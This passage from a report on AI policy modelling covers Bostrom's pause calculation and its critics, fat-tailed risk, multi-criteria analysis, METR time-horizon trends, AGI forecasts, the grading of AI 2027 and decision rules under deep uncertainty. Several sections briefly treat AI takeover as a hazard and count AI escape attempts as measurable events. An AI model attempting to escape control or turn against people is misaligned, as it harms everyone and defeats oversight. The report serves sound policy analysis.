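A modest discount rate cuts the 97 per cent by more than half, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away. But if life after launch is much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want to reach that life sooner.

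So far the model assumes that safety research advances at a constant pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system is ready to launch, since people can then test it and use it to help with the research. He assumes very fast progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year and then a long slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to get a system ready quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it.

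He also models safety tests. The true risk at the start of the pause could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, and the chance of failing it equals the current risk. Under the best policy, the launch date now depends on the results, so developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing only helps if they are willing to wait when the system fails.

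The best length of wait also depends on how ordinary death rates change. Waiting would become more dangerous if near-superintelligent AI made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, and safer if there were an anti-ageing treatment. In the basic model, raising life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 to 200 years lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to about 24 years.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

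Most of the criticism concerns the people his model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds it striking that a philosopher known for his work on the far future ignores future generations. Adding them to the basic model lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 17 years if all future people together count as much as the long lives that superintelligence offers to people alive today. If they count ten times as much, the best wait is 39 years and the risk at launch falls below 1 per cent. These results assume that future people will exist unless AI kills everyone.

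Bostrom states this limit and leaves the view that includes future people for later work. He has since told critics that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, and that it may be one part of a more plausible position. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That may describe how they spend money, but it is a weak reason to accept a high risk of extinction, because a government can neglect future people and still care whether there are any.

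Häggström also objects that the calculation ignores what existing people want, since many care about humanity's future as well as their own health. He guesses, without survey evidence, that most people would refuse a chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Bostrom does consider love for particular people but argues that its effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren might want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake. His argument doesn't account for concern about people not yet born.

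Häggström also thinks that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble. He does not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. A calculation based on life expectancy does not account for consent, because a gamble gets the same score whether people chose it or a company imposed it on them. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström regards that disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility for a paper that policymakers may take literally.

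An average also doesn't show how a policy distributes its gains. Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. Under the simple model, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would then be worthwhile, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours an earlier launch. If a life is essentially complete at about 70, the young have the most to lose, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects that view because people restored to full health would have good reasons to go on living. He does not model what happens if only the rich can afford the treatment.

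The comparison also depends on which alternatives it includes. Slower medical research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom tests the effect of a large fall in death rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is or include the possibility in his main results. He has replied to critics that longevity research has so far moved slowly. The models also leave out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under a dictator who controls the AI. They score every failed launch as zero further years of life, and a negative score would lower the acceptable risk.

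The surgery comparison is still a useful reply to anyone who assumes delay has no downside. The 97 per cent figure is a poor guide to policy because it depends on leaving out future people, the option to wait and any preference for getting benefits sooner.

### When the tail decides everything

Martin Weitzman raised a different problem in a 2009 result about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. He argued that a cost-benefit calculation can give an infinite answer when the probability of extreme outcomes is not low enough.

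A simplified example is a series of possible disasters, each of which leaves people with half the consumption of the one before. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. To find the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar, we multiply its value in each disaster by that disaster's probability and add up the results. If each disaster is a tenth as likely as the last, each term in the sum is 0.4 times the one before, and the total is finite. If each is a third as likely, each term is 4/3 times the one before, and the total is infinite. People should then be willing to give up almost everything today to have one more guaranteed dollar in the future. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

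Weitzman thought that climate scientists could not rule out a fat tail. They have few observations of extreme warming, so they cannot be sure of the distribution's shape or its average, and more data about ordinary years would hardly help.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It needs a utility function in which an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would spend almost everything they own to prevent the tiniest risk of ruin, and nobody does. Weitzman accepted that a modeller can make the answer finite by limiting how bad things can get. But the answer then depends on that limit, and choosing it is again a judgment about the value of civilisation.

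Extinction sets such a limit in Jones's model, because it has a value of zero and no outcome is worse. The theorem therefore does not automatically apply to AI risk, although a model that included endless suffering could bring the problem back. AI models can also produce infinite benefits. With a risk aversion of 0.7 and 30 per cent growth, the aligned future in Growiec and Prettner's model has infinite value, so the planner would accept a 99 per cent risk of extinction for a chance of reaching it. An infinite result in either direction is a sign that the analyst has extended a utility function far beyond the range where it has been tested. Weitzman's argument remains useful as a practical warning that the average may depend almost entirely on the outcomes researchers know least about.

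### Keeping the outcomes separate

An analyst also doesn't have to convert everything into one unit. Multi-criteria analysis scores each policy on several outcome measures and shows the results side by side. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Benefits delayed | Who controls advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10% | None | Several companies |
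| One-year slowdown | 8% | 1 year | Several companies under a regulator |
| Three-year slowdown | 7% | 3 years | One government agency |
| One-year ban with a military exemption | 9% | 1 year | The armed forces |

Analysts can rule out some options without agreeing about values. The ban with a military exemption delays benefits as much as the one-year slowdown and leaves a higher risk, so the only reason to choose it would be a preference for putting the armed forces in charge. Plotting the other three options by risk and delay gives a trade-off curve, on which reducing one increases the other. The first year of delay lowers risk by 2 percentage points, but the next two years together lower it by only 1. When policies can vary in many ways, a computer can search for the ones on the curve.

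People can also use the curve to see which policy their preferences imply. If only risk and delay are counted, full speed is best for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be less bad than losing 50 years of AI's benefits. The one-year slowdown is best if the catastrophe is equivalent to losing between 50 and 200 years, and the three-year slowdown is best above that. A minister who cannot put a number on D may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 200.

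Many versions of multi-criteria analysis then combine the measures with weights, which can mislead. Suppose an analyst scores the three slowdown options from 0 to 100 on risk and delay and gives both measures equal weight. The one-year slowdown scores 67 and the other two score 50 each. Suppose the analyst then adds a 20-year slowdown that reduces the risk to 5 per cent. Almost nobody wants this option, but it widens the range of both measures. The three-year slowdown now scores 72.5 and ranks above the one-year slowdown, which scores 67.5. The meaning of "safety counts for half" depends on the range of outcomes being scored, so people need to reconsider the weights whenever that range changes.

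The last column of the table is harder to score. People may care about autonomy, meaning a say in decisions that shape their lives, and regard no amount of extra income as compensation for losing it. Analysts can treat such a concern as a condition that every policy must meet, as Häggström does with majority consent. The condition must be precise enough to apply, and a strict one may rule out every option, including doing nothing. For fair distribution, analysts can report results for separate groups, as Benzell and Ye did for workers with different skills. Separate results could show, for example, that a slowdown protects the young but shortens the lives of the seriously ill by several years. Readers would still have to decide who should come first, but an average would hide that choice from them.

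Economists object that any choice still implies a value for what it gives up. A government that picks the one-year slowdown over the three-year one has accepted an extra percentage point of risk in return for two years of benefits. Separate measures at least let people see that trade-off before they choose, and two ministers with very different values of D may find that they support the same policy.

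## Setting and testing a model's numbers without a historical record

Two ministers who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be still need to know how much a slowdown would reduce its probability. Any model used to estimate that reduction contains numbers that somebody had to choose.

Calibration means adjusting a model's numbers until its results match what people have already observed. Epoch AI did this when it set θ in GATE so that software efficiency would start out growing at today's rate. Validation means comparing the results with observations that nobody used for calibration. Meteorologists who tune a weather model on records up to 2015 can validate it on the years since. (Forecasters also use "calibrated" in another sense. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent happen.)

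Modellers cannot use past cases to set or test the hazard rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. AI has been developed for years without a takeover, and very different hazard rates fit that record about equally well. In Gan's model of a single AI company, the hazard rate starts at 0.005 a month. The chance of getting through a year safely is 94 per cent at that rate and 99.4 per cent at a tenth of it. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after a safe year, give the lower one a probability of only 51 per cent. A longer safe record would help less than it seems to, because each new generation of AI may have a different hazard rate.

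### Where the numbers come from

The table sorts the main inputs of an AI policy model by the evidence for them.

| Evidence | Inputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trends | Training compute; spending on chips; length of the tasks AI can complete | The trend may change |
| Analogies | Delay between an invention and its economic effects; how often near-disasters become disasters | AI may differ in the respect that matters |
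| Judgment alone | Capability level at which danger begins; protection gained from a year of safety research | No observation can correct it yet |

Electricity is the usual analogy for slow economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, cites research on American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help companies adopt it, so a modeller could defend a delay of either three years or thirty.

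Nuclear near-misses show why it is hard to estimate the risk of a disaster that has not happened. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has had ten incidents like this. If each had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war was about 10 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was 65 per cent. Historians can count the incidents, but they can't tell from the absence of war whether the chance per incident was closer to 1 or 10 per cent. Anyone who counts AI systems' attempts to escape control will likewise not know how likely each attempt was to end in disaster.

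The estimated value of safety research is supported by even less evidence. Gan's figure, that it removes 8.3 per cent of later hazard each month, is based on the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would lower the probability of takeover to 40 per cent. A guess of 60 per cent would have given about 3.6 per cent a month. Both figures are illustrative, and no experiment favours either.

### METR's time horizons

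Measured trends can also give very different forecasts. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software and research tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes.

The horizon's growth rate depends on which models the analyst counts. The table starts from those 320 minutes and extends each of METR's fitted trends by three years.

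| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 48-fold | About six working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 330-fold | Almost one working year |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 5,000-fold | About 14 working years |

A system with the first horizon could take on a medium-sized project, while one with the last could do alone work that would take a person a third of a career. All three rows come from the same table of measurements.

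The choice between them depends on why growth sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. This is plausible because a company can quickly raise that share from a few per cent but can't raise it above 100. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would instead distrust the slower trends.

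The result also depends on the tasks. METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the new tasks changed the scores of existing models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and that for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, where the projection begins. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) adds that METR later judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. It also reports a corrected doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval alone allows for growth of between 120-fold and 1,500-fold in three years.

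### What forecasters expect, and of what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of 103 AI researchers polled in October 2026 said AGI already existed. The pollsters defined it as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person.

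Other forecasts put AGI between one and many years away. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted AGI for 2027 but did not define it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score that prediction. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has moved his date to 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives his definition. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, instead forecasts when the automated coder will arrive. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

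The latest dates come from larger groups. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 results. Sarma and colleagues report forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

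| Forecaster | Date | What would have to exist |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | 2027 | "AGI", undefined |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers |
| Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | About 2033 | AI that meets the site's own tests, which are easier than many definitions of AGI |
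| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Machines that outperform people at every task |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2047 | Same as for LEAP experts |
| LEAP experts | 2050 | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | Full automation of labour |

The survey and LEAP dates are medians, and LEAP's are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. If AGI does arrive before 2100, experts put the chance of it arriving by 2039 at 25 per cent and by 2065 at 75 per cent.

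Some of these dates soon became outdated. In November, after a METR report had led many forecasters to shorten their timelines, Mowshowitz disagreed with the AI Futures Project in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance that superintelligence able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

Differences in definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts. The researchers in the 2023 survey put full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task, although the two sound similar. But Sarma and colleagues find substantial disagreement even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and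 the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A modeller who copies one typical expert's range therefore understates the overall standard deviation by about 30 per cent.

People who gave earlier dates have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. This is useful evidence about the near future, weaker evidence about 2040, and no evidence about whether AI will be dangerous.

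### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking people for probabilities. When analysts use it to ask about dikes or volcanoes, they can first ask test questions they know the answers to, then give more weight to the experts who do well. Nobody knows which test questions would pick out good forecasters of AGI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for choosing between AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast. In a tournament on existential risk, the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured debate.

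The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of expert. According to Sarma and colleagues, different ways of asking about the same definition of advanced AI shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because one question had asked panellists to predict other people's later verdict on progress, a problem readers discuss under *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 per cent, so the answer can't be read as the probability of rapid progress.

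Older AGI predictions give little reason for confidence. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 forecasts that found no discernible difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction, though the sample was small.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario includes enough figures for readers to check. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought specific hypotheses were worth offering even when a particular one is unlikely.

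AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each result into a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace, averaged across categories, was about 0.65. Across individual predictions, the mean was 0.75 and the median was 0.84, but seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and the group did not want these to dominate.

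The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The group predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in the group's forecasting model but 0.66 times the pace in its published graph. The two ratios differ because the graph contained an error.

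At 65 per cent of the original pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* repeated the exercise in August with newer predictions and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the original.

The grading is a real test, which few AI forecasts have faced, although the group graded its own predictions. It covers only the start of the scenario. The claims that matter most for policy are about what happens after AI automates research and whether AI then turns against people, and the 2025 figures provide little evidence about either. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

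### RAND's review of the field

Sarma and colleagues find similar weaknesses throughout AI forecasting. AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its date can yet be compared with the actual date. Forecasters can build a track record on precise, short-term questions but may do much worse on vague, long-term ones.

The tests that researchers use to track progress become less useful as models improve. MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent three years later, and leading models' scores have since been so close that the exam hardly distinguishes between them. Some of the gain may come from models having seen the questions in training. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57 per cent of the time, which suggests such exposure.

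Much of the evidence also depends on the companies under study. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard, not the version it released. The best data on how much AI speeds up AI research are private company records.

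Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a schedule for the whole industry, and he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. If a frightening forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts, it becomes almost impossible to validate. Suppose a model gives a 75 per cent probability of takeover if AI development continues at full speed, governments slow it down, and no takeover follows. That outcome wouldn't show whether the estimate was right or badly wrong, because the estimate was for full-speed development.

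The review rates compute and investment trends as high in robustness, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how a chosen policy would change the outcome, as the slowdown decision requires.

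### Crisis games

Policy models also need to assume how officials will behave in a crisis, and no official has yet faced an AGI crisis. RAND has run games to try to learn how they might behave. Rich Girven, who works on the games, counts 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to roughly 13 players per session. Players have included policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

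In the Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks the government for help. Over six sessions, players repeatedly wanted a credible way to verify such claims and the ability to act fast. Sarma and colleagues report that the players' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

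A modeller should therefore be wary of giving the government one fixed response. The games are weaker evidence about how often a government would choose a particular policy, and Girven says they are meant for preparedness rather than prediction. Players have little at stake in a two-hour exercise, and there were only six sessions. Even if all six groups had refused to slow AI down, up to 39 per cent of such groups might still be willing to slow it down, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

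### Tests that remain possible

A modeller who cannot test a whole model can still test its components. One example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which also supplied GATE's estimate of the compute needed for full automation. According to a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong comments on the *AI 2027* grading, she came close on companies' spending and on the price of computing power. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, and they improved by 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold gains. That error, together with a few smaller ones in the same direction, threw off the whole estimate. Her forecast for algorithms relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

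Sensitivity analysis shows which components most need checking. The analyst changes one input at a time and watches the result. The AI Futures Project's simplest forecasting method suits this well. It uses "coding uplift" U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate. The number of months until the automated coder arrives is then

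D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where D is the doubling time in months and U* is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are U = 2, D = 5 and U* = 20. The table changes each in turn, using other figures the group mentions.

| Inputs | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 |
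| Uplift today is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

Today's uplift matters most, and researchers can measure it, so better experiments would narrow the forecast considerably. Surveys may not be enough, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. METR thinks its own low figure is biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

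Modellers also compare models with different structures, because changing the inputs cannot reveal a wrong equation. The AI Futures Project can set the capability an automated coder requires from coding uplift, METR's time horizons or the leading company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he chose the parameters for all three, and the group admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland still makes his forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes. He did the same with the previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he now thinks his own forecast of 2030 was closer.

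The important test of a policy model is whether the ranking of policies stays the same when the model's structure changes. In an invented example, a slowdown doubles development time while research removes 40 per cent of the hazard. This makes catastrophe more likely if all the danger is state hazard, and less likely if it is all step hazard. An analyst who runs only one version will recommend a policy with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

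The best substitute for a historical record is a prediction that could soon be proved wrong. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed, which suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress.

Such predictions have to be precise. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, but notes that the claim is hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable claim, gave it about a 6 per cent chance, and asked for intermediate predictions. Hazard models especially need these. In Gan's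 model, for example, most of the danger comes in the last few months, so a modeller would have to add earlier events that can be counted, such as escape attempts.

### Is an untested model worse than none?

Pindyck's complaint that climate models make guesses look more precise than they are applies even more strongly to AI, where the guesses rest on less evidence. A government with a model might be less aware that it is guessing than a government without one. It might forget that Gan's 75 per cent began as an example, and choose a twelve-month pause over a six-month one because of a small numerical difference that no measurement supports.

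Weather forecasters test their models against a crude rule, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. The same test can show whether a model's short-term AI forecasts are worse than using no model. *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 10.5 points too high, while assuming no progress would have been only 2.5 points too low. Its revenue forecast was much better than assuming no growth, because OpenAI's revenue grew even faster than the scenario projected. Because the same model can do worse than a crude rule on one question and much better on another, policymakers should ask for this comparison for each forecast before using it.

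No such comparison is possible for the probability of catastrophe, so the claim depends on how people use the model. If they read the output as a forecast, an untested model can easily do harm. If they use it to work out what their own assumptions imply, they need correct arithmetic rather than validation. For example, if three companies each impose a 1 per cent monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk is 42 per cent, and that calculation is correct whatever the true monthly risk is. A written model also lets critics find its errors, as Metcalf and Stock argued about climate models.

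Agreement between models is less reassuring when they all leave out the same thing. If ten models all treat alignment research as reducing the danger of misuse, they may all favour the same slowdown. Running each model a thousand times will make the agreement look stronger without revealing what they omit.

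## Rules for choosing when probabilities are missing

A model can show how each policy would turn out in each future, even when nobody can say how likely those futures are. A government then needs a rule for choosing one policy from the table of outcomes. Decision theorists have proposed several rules, which often select different policies from the same table.

In the following invented example, each policy has a score out of 100 that combines safety with the benefits of AI. In future A, alignment is easy. In future B, it is hard but safety research is productive, and in future C, it is hard and safety research makes almost no progress.

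| | A: alignment easy | B: hard, research productive | C: hard, research unproductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Short pause | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Long halt | 40 | 55 | 45 |

No policy is best everywhere. Full speed wins in A, the pause in B and the halt in C.

### Four rules for one table

The expected-value rule, which underlies predict-then-act, is to choose the policy with the highest probability-weighted average. An optimist who gives A, B and C probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent gets averages of 83 for full speed, 76.5 for the pause and 42 for the halt, and so chooses full speed.

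Someone with no idea which future is likelier might give them equal weights, a practice that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace. The pause then scores highest, with 57, against 47 for the halt and 43 for full speed. But this result depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. If she splits C into three versions, in which research fails for lack of time, talent or ideas, each with the same scores as C, there are five futures weighted at 20 per cent each. Without any new information about AI, the ranking changes, and the halt beats the pause by 46 to 40.

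Under maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, the decision-maker chooses the policy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 10 for full speed, 15 for the pause and 40 for the halt, so maximin favours the halt. Splitting C doesn't change this, because each policy's worst score stays the same.

Maximin is extremely cautious. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) gives an example in which the reader may open only one sealed envelope. One envelope contains either $201 or $202. Another contains one of six amounts ranging from $2 to $500 million. Under maximin, the reader should choose the first envelope because it guarantees at least $201. In the AI example, the halt would win even if the pause scored 100 in both A and B.

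Minimax regret uses each policy's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best policy's score in the same future. In future A, for example, the halt scores 40 and full speed scores 100, so the halt's regret is 60.

| | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Short pause | 15 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Long halt | 60 | 15 | 0 | 60 |

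Under minimax regret, the preferred policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest, which is the pause. Maximin favours the halt because the halt protects against C. Minimax regret also accounts for what would be lost by halting if alignment turned out to be easy.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means setting a standard and accepting a policy that meets it. A government considering several futures can choose the policy that meets the standard in the most futures. If the standard is 40, it chooses the halt, which meets the standard in all three. If the standard is 50, it chooses the pause, which meets it in two futures, while each of the other policies meets it in only one. If the standard is 90, only full speed meets it, and only in future A. The choice of standard can therefore determine which policy is chosen, much as the choice of probabilities can in an expected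 value calculation. This is less of a problem when the standard comes from outside the analysis, such as from a legal limit on risk. Choosing a robust policy, one that performs acceptably over a wide range of futures, is also a form of satisficing.

### How a rejected policy can change the choice

Now suppose the list of policies also includes a permanent ban. It scores 20 in A and 10 in B, because people lose almost all the benefits of AI, and 90 in C, where no other policy keeps them safe for long.

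The ban raises the best available score in C from 45 to 90, so every other policy has 45 more points of regret there.

| | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Short pause | 15 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Long halt | 60 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Ban | 80 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

The halt now ranks first under minimax regret. Adding the ban reversed the order of the pause and the halt, even though the ban ties for last place and the scores of the other two haven't changed. This result is open to the objection from irrelevant alternatives, which holds that a choice between two policies shouldn't depend on whether a third, which nobody is going to adopt, is also available.

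Expected value doesn't have this problem. Whether the pause beats the halt depends only on the two policies' scores and the probabilities, so no single set of probabilities could justify choosing the pause before the ban was added to the list and the halt afterwards. Maximin also gives the same answer with and without the ban.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that the ban is relevant because it shows that a score of 90 is possible in C, so the pause wastes a bigger opportunity than anyone had realised. This is fair if the ban is a real option. But if a court then rules that a ban would be unlawful, a government following the rule would go back to the pause, even though it had learned nothing about AI or about how well the pause and the halt would work.

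Officials can also exploit this weakness. One who wants the halt to win could propose a ban that she knows will lose. Weighted scores in multi-criteria analysis have a similar flaw, as the 20-year slowdown in the earlier example showed. A government can guard against such manipulation by agreeing on the list of policies before anyone calculates regret, then checking whether removing any policy changes the winner. In the original table, the pause wins whichever of its two rivals is removed. With the ban on the list, removing the ban changes the winner, and officials can argue openly about whether it belongs there.

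### Minimax regret in climate policy

The economist Charles Manski and two co-authors have applied minimax regret to climate change, where modellers usually average when they disagree. Climate scientists average the results of different models, although good performance on past data hasn't proved to be a sign that a model will predict the future well. The IPCC has acknowledged that "no universal, robust method" exists for weighting the models. Some economists have likewise averaged the discount rates that their colleagues propose.

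DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, avoid both averages. They built a much simpler model than DICE. The total cost of a policy is

∫ ½ × (α × A² + β × T²) × e^(−δt) dt

where A is the amount by which the policy cuts emissions at time t, T is warming and δ is the discount rate. The constants α and β set the costs of cutting emissions and of climate damage. Warming is proportional to all the carbon that people have emitted so far:

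T = m × cumulative emissions

The value of m comes from one of six large climate models and ranges from about 1.6 to 2.4°C per trillion tonnes of carbon. The discount rate can be any whole percentage from 1 to 7, which gives 42 combinations of rate and climate model. The economists found the cheapest policy for each combination. They then calculated how much each of those 42 policies, and a policy of doing nothing, would cost if a different combination were correct. A policy's regret is its extra cost compared with the cheapest policy for the correct combination.

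They repeated this for nine pairs of α and β, and each time the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a discount rate of 2 per cent. Even under the most sensitive climate model, warming peaked below 2°C in seven cases. In the other two, both with the highest assumed cost of cutting emissions, it peaked at 2.2 and 2.7°C.

The rule seems to favour a low rate because doing too little is a much bigger mistake if the low rate is right than if the high rate is right. They estimate that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, climate change costs 0.79 per cent of the present value of all future output if nobody acts and 0.51 per cent under the best policy. At 1 per cent, those figures are 42 and 3.5 per cent.

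The result therefore depends on which rates are on the list. DeCanio and colleagues start their list at 1 per cent because their problem has no solution at zero. A list that started at 0.5 per cent might well have produced an answer below 2 per cent. The rule removes the need to weight the rates, but someone still has to choose which to include, and the most extreme ones can matter most.

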